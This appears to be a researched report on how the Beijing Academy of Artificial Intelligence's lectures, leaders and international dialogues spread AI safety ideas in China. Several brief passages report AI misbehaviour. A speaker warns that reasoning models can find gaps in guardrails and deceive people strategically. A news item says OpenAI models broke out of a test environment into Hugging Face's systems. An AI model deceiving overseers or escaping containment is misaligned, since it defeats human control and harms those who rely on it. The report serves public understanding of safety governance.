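He did give a good example of why testing isn't enough. Researchers had beaten a leading Go program by letting it surround their stones while they surrounded its stones in a larger loop, which it failed to notice. One of them used the trick to win more than half his games without a computer's help. The program had seemed unbeatable because its usual opponents didn't play that way.

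### Rules for the people who build AI

In the dialogue with Russell, Yao argued that even a machine that obeys perfectly can be dangerous in the wrong hands. "We should not assume that machines are fair," he said. A machine's owners might want to change other people's behaviour and hide that intention inside a complicated program. In the veto example, the person with the veto could be the one who means harm. Yao thought people had to settle their own problems before asking how to control AI, and he called for a system of governance before an arms race began.

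Russell thought a race was already under way between companies that had said they would keep building more powerful systems whatever the risks. He warned that people could lose control of their future, as gorillas had lost control of theirs to humans. In a later interview, reported in Yicai Global's *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*, he said that technology had value only if people could trust it to remain under their control.

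Altman, the head of one of those companies, opened the forum by proposing international cooperation. Science and Technology Daily (2023) reported that he predicted AI would surpass human expertise in almost every domain within a decade. He wanted countries to agree on common standards through an inclusive process, and to build trust by making it possible to verify that powerful systems are developed safely. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, according to Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023).

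Verification is the difficult part. Nuclear inspectors can look for scarce materials and large plants. AI inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but they would also need to know what the chips were doing, and someone can copy a finished model to another computer. Altman suggested starting with researchers, who could share advances in safety while respecting companies' intellectual property. That would be easier to agree on, but it wouldn't let a government check whether a rival was keeping its promises.

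Altman said that GPT-4 was better aligned than OpenAI's earlier work. He recommended research on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. The approach could work where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with Tegmark's proofs. It would fail if the supervising system missed the same mistakes or was itself deceptive.

Altman also had a commercial interest in the rules. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) noted that weeks earlier he had said OpenAI might leave the European Union over a proposed AI law. Cooperation between governments looked hard in 2023, after the United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that geopolitical tension could prevent a general international rule, though narrower cooperation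 might be possible. BAAI's Huang Tiejun was more hopeful about controlling AI. He compared AI with people, since both are intelligent and unpredictable, and said that managing AI was difficult but not impossible.

Tegmark thought fear of extinction could lead the two countries to cooperate. Each has a reason to get there first if AI only offers power, but neither gains by winning if uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, and he called the contest a "suicide race". The argument works only if both governments believe the danger is real and that being first wouldn't help them control it. LeCun's position shows how a well-informed person could reject that premise.

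In the meantime, Tegmark wanted to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 while other AI research continued. Companies would then have to convince experts that such a system's benefits outweighed its harms, as drug companies do before selling a medicine. He told the Beijing audience that the pause would mainly affect some Western companies. Chinese developers have since released models well beyond GPT-4, so the same limit would now stop work in both China and the West, and each side would need a way to check that the other had complied.

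## How do the recordings spread safety ideas in China, and with what effect?

No published work measures how BAAI's recordings affect Chinese views on AI safety, and no viewing figures are known for any safety talk on its Bilibili channel. There is better evidence that BAAI has influence through people. Its leaders have signed international warnings and met officials, and a panel at its 2024 conference gave the first clear sign that China might set up an AI safety institute.

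### From the hall to the audience

Most of the audience figures are for live streams. The Foreign Affairs Office of Beijing Municipal Government's *2020 BAAI Conference opens online* (2020) reports that about 150,000 people watched the opening of the 2020 conference, which went online because of the pandemic. BAAI's figure for 2026 is 5 million, 33 times as high, but it covers the whole conference. View totals can also count one person several times, and they are a poor guide to an event's importance. AAP's *JXQ AI Forum 2026 Unveils New AI-Driven Growth Paradigms for Industry-City Integration* reports 7.2 million online views for another Beijing forum, although only 2,200 people attended it, compared with 10,000 at BAAI's conference.

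Bilibili has the right audience for recordings. Huanqiu's *B站2024年科技内容总观看量超240亿次* (2024) reports that the site had 107 million daily users, and that people played its AI videos 20 million times a day in 2024. Daily plays had grown by 80% in a year and the number of new AI videos by 55%. Of the more than 200 million users interested in technology, 70% were aged 18 to 30 and 70% were men. The figures come from Bilibili's own white paper on the phone and computer industry, and the company had a commercial reason to present its audience well.

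Technical lectures probably get very little of this attention. The whole FAI-Seminar playlist has had about 1% as many plays as Bilibili's AI videos get in a day.

Talks by foreign speakers also need translating, and no BAAI recording of a safety talk is confirmed to have Chinese subtitles. The nearest case is PingWest's page on Yann LeCun's 2023 talk, which has a Chinese summary written by ChatGPT above a rough English transcript. The summary ends with self-supervised learning and the importance of planning. Readers who wanted LeCun's full argument about controlling AI had to read the English transcript.

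There is no confirmed written summary of a safety talk on the BAAI Community site either. BAAI's notices on the programmers' site CSDN advertised events beforehand, so they couldn't include what speakers said.

The spread of safety ideas through the press is better documented. Wallstreetcn, a financial news service, covered the dialogue between Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell on the day it took place, and its headline carried a warning against assuming that machines are fair. The coverage could bring the idea to investors who would never watch a safety forum.

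But editors choose what to report, and safety talks at the conference compete for coverage with BAAI's own product launches. In 2026 the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) led its report with Physis-v0.1, a BAAI model of how the physical world works. China Securities Journal led with four AI agents, including one that helps doctors diagnose heart disease from scans. BAAI's press release, carried by Barchart, lists AI safety among the conference's subjects and mentions a live podcast in which Huang Tiejun and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, discussed the risks of autonomous agents.

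### BAAI's standing and its leaders' views

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that academics in China often carry policy ideas to officials. BAAI is well placed to help them because it has government backing and close ties to Peking University and Tsinghua. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls it a key convener for technical AI work in Beijing. When such an institute holds a forum on losing control of AI, other researchers can probably take it as a sign that the subject is acceptable.

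Public statements by BAAI's leaders are also some evidence of what they believe. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay from a newsletter on Chinese AI, notes that prominent people generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party but have considerable freedom on issues where its leadership hasn't settled on a position.

Huang has written about advanced AI since at least 2015, when he argued that nothing fundamental prevented a machine "superbrain" from surpassing the human brain. He was hopeful about the result but unsure whether people would meet "angels or devils". In a 2021 paper, he, Gao Wen and others identified three sources of danger: models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "consciousness" that people can't control.

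Logogram finds the paper muddled in places. For example, the paper proposes evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary a set of candidates and keep the best, as a feasible way to give a machine human values. It then calls this extremely difficult and concludes that only emulating a whole brain would work.

In 2023 Huang signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he was arguing for faster work on defences instead. He said people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. He has also called for spending as much effort on the risks as on development, though he doubted this was realistic.

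BAAI doesn't seem to follow that advice in its own research. Logogram says BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. Singer and colleagues do count it among the Chinese institutions that have done substantial work on safety evaluations, but they add that the quality of such evaluations is sometimes unclear. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 study by the think tank IAPS, concludes that BAAI's main contribution is probably to international cooperation.

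The same study lists both Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, as having expressed concern about extreme risks. The views of Wang Zhongyuan, the institute's current director, are less clear. He signed the Beijing "red lines" of 2024, which rule out AI self-improvement without human approval. At the 2026 conference he joined a panel whose members, according to Barchart, agreed that self-evolving AI might drive future advances. The two positions are compatible if people approve each step, but BAAI's account of the panel doesn't include that condition.

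### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

At each of these meetings, Chinese and Western scientists spend a few days agreeing on a statement about AI risk. Yoshua Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first. The Safe AI Forum has run the later ones with different partners.

| Dialogue | Partner or convener | BAAI leaders known to have signed |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin | Zhang Hongjiang |
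| Beijing, March 2024 | BAAI | Huang, Wang and Zhang Hongjiang |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Wang and Zhang Hongjiang |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | None confirmed |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | None confirmed |

The gaps don't mean that BAAI's leaders refused to sign, because the list of signatories from IDAIS, which organises the dialogues, is clearly incomplete for Shanghai. It marks only the former diplomat Fu Ying as a signatory there, but Huanqiu reports that Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed. A signature may also represent more than BAAI. In 2023, Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research described Zhang Hongjiang as both an adviser to BAAI and one of the institute's own visiting professors.

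On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is the most direct known case of ideas from a BAAI event reaching people in power, and it didn't depend on a recording.

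In the most recent statement, the London group warned that people outside governments, with very few resources, would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published the text in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The statement calls for testing before release, especially for the most advanced open-weight models, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. This is awkward for BAAI, which has released more than 200 open-source models, with over a billion downloads. Most are probably not powerful enough to raise this concern, but a future one might be.

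### The evidence for influence

Logogram argues that prominent scientists shape Chinese opinion. Most of the statements it cites are in Chinese, and many come from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not publicized in English. The statements must therefore have their main effect in China, where people with a moderate interest in AI will have heard few views more authoritative than these.

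This is a good argument about who hears the warnings, but it doesn't show that the warnings persuade anyone, since a listener might dismiss them or have agreed already. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such warnings compiled by the American research institute MIRI, has the same limitation. One of its examples is a speech to diplomats, in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

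Students at Beijing's two leading universities are a likely audience for BAAI's lectures. In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 518 students there and 510 at Tsinghua for *How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI?* (2024). A single survey can show what students think, but not whether a lecture changed their minds. To find that out, researchers would have to survey similar students before and after some of them watched a lecture.

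The best evidence of an effect on policy comes from the BAAI Conference in June 2024. General news coverage gave little sign of it, but IAPS records a safety forum at both the 2023 and 2024 conferences and names Russell and Victoria Krakovna among the foreign speakers. During a panel discussion in 2024, Max Tegmark's comments led several Chinese participants to speak enthusiastically about a possible Chinese AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues found no immediate indication before then that China might create one.

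The following month, the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists BAAI among its members.

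The order of events makes BAAI's influence plausible, but there were other causes. Britain and the United States had announced their institutes in November 2023, which gave Chinese experts a reason to want their own. Zeng announced a separate Chinese AI Safety Network in the same month as the panel, and several groups seemed to be competing to become the national institute. The panel may have encouraged people who were already working toward one.

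CnAISDA's effect inside China also looks limited. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented the country abroad and showed few signs of testing models itself. In 2025, AI Frontiers reported that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. Singer and colleagues saw a possible sign of wider influence in a speech by Xi Jinping, but thought the government's support probably came mostly from wanting to take part in international discussions.

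Even when Chinese officials talk about "AI safety", they may not mean the dangers Hinton and Russell described. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require safety assessments, but these focus mainly on politically sensitive content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against assuming that Chinese and Western ideas of safety are converging, and cites as an example a safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies signed in December 2024.

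### How Bilibili viewers respond to lectures

Comments on a lecture might show whether viewers discuss its ideas and pass them on. In *Preaching and Teaching*, Fang Xiangjing (2023) studied the comments on two popular videos from Luo Xiang's criminal-law channel, one that encouraged people to learn and one that taught them some law. Fang used a program to collect the exchanges between commenters and mapped them as a network, with each person as a point and each exchange as a link.

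One of Fang's measures was density, the share of possible links that actually exist. If n people comment and there are m links, counting a reply from A to B separately from one from B to A, then

density = m / (n(n − 1)).

A hypothetical network of 1,000 people and 5,000 links would have a density of about 0.5%. Fang found low density in both networks, as expected when thousands of strangers comment. People formed distinct clusters and often replied to each other, and short chains of replies connected most of them. A few opinion leaders had far more links than the rest. They mattered more under the teaching video, where groups of three connected people were also more prominent. Fang concluded that commenters there could reach agreement more easily.

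If the same pattern held for BAAI's lectures, a few knowledgeable commenters could strongly affect how everyone else understood a talk. But both videos Fang studied were hits from one channel, and ordinary viewers readily argue about right and wrong in legal cases. Far fewer people could argue about whether a proof of safety covers a neural network's surroundings, and a lecture with a few thousand plays may attract too few comments to form a network of commenters. Fang also studied links between people, which can't show what silent viewers thought or whether anyone learned anything.

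### Other channels for the same ideas

Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's vice-president for safety research, gave a talk on AI safety for the general public at a 2024 science evening run by Bilibili, not BAAI. According to DataFunTalk's *OpenAI VP Lilian Weng Departs and Shares Full AI Safety Talk Transcript*, she compared training from human feedback to training a dog, and alignment to the magic band that tightens round the Monkey King's head in *Journey to the West*. Huanqiu also compared the Beijing red lines to this band. A comparison familiar to Chinese viewers probably reaches the public better than a technical lecture, although there are no viewing figures for Weng's talk either.

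Dao Insights' *What is BiliBili doing at the World AI Conference?* reports that Bilibili has since run its own programme at the conference in Shanghai, with live video podcasts about AI news. Viewers can therefore follow AI news on Bilibili without finding BAAI's channel.

The Shanghai conference has more political weight than BAAI's conference. Premier Li Qiang spoke at its 2025 opening before more than 1,200 guests, according to China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025). Concordia AI held a safety forum there in July 2024 with Bengio, Gao Wen and others, and put every speech on YouTube. YouTube suits foreign viewers, but China blocks it, so Bilibili is a much better place to reach Chinese students.

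Concordia AI now runs a risk-monitoring platform as well as organising talks. The new version, presented at its 2026 forum, tracks more than 80 models from 16 companies. According to Economic Information Daily, it covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The platform gives regulators and developers results they can use directly, whereas a lecture can only persuade them to look for such results.

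Chinese university leaders now also make arguments that came mostly from foreign speakers at BAAI in 2023. At another forum in Shanghai in July 2026, Gao Xinbo, the president of Xidian University, said that adding guardrails to a finished model no longer worked, because a model that can reason and plan can find the gaps and deceive people strategically. Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) distinguished between making AI afraid, unable and unwilling to do harm. He told the forum that most current work was still on the first, Science and Technology Daily reported.

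News events can change minds too. That month, the China Association for Science and Technology held an AI ethics forum in Beijing. China News Service's report on the forum also mentioned that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. An incident like that may worry people who have never heard a safety lecture.

By November 2026, staff at China's leading AI companies were publicly discussing the risks of their own open models. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, said closed models were dangerous too, but that open release might add to the danger. In response, his colleagues were analysing models and limiting some abilities of the open ones. Liu Dayiheng of Alibaba's Qwen project agreed, adding that a company can't withdraw an open model and that other developers can get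 round its safeguards. 赵 (2026), in *从"系好安全带"到"以人为本"，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全*, reports these remarks but doesn't connect them to BAAI.
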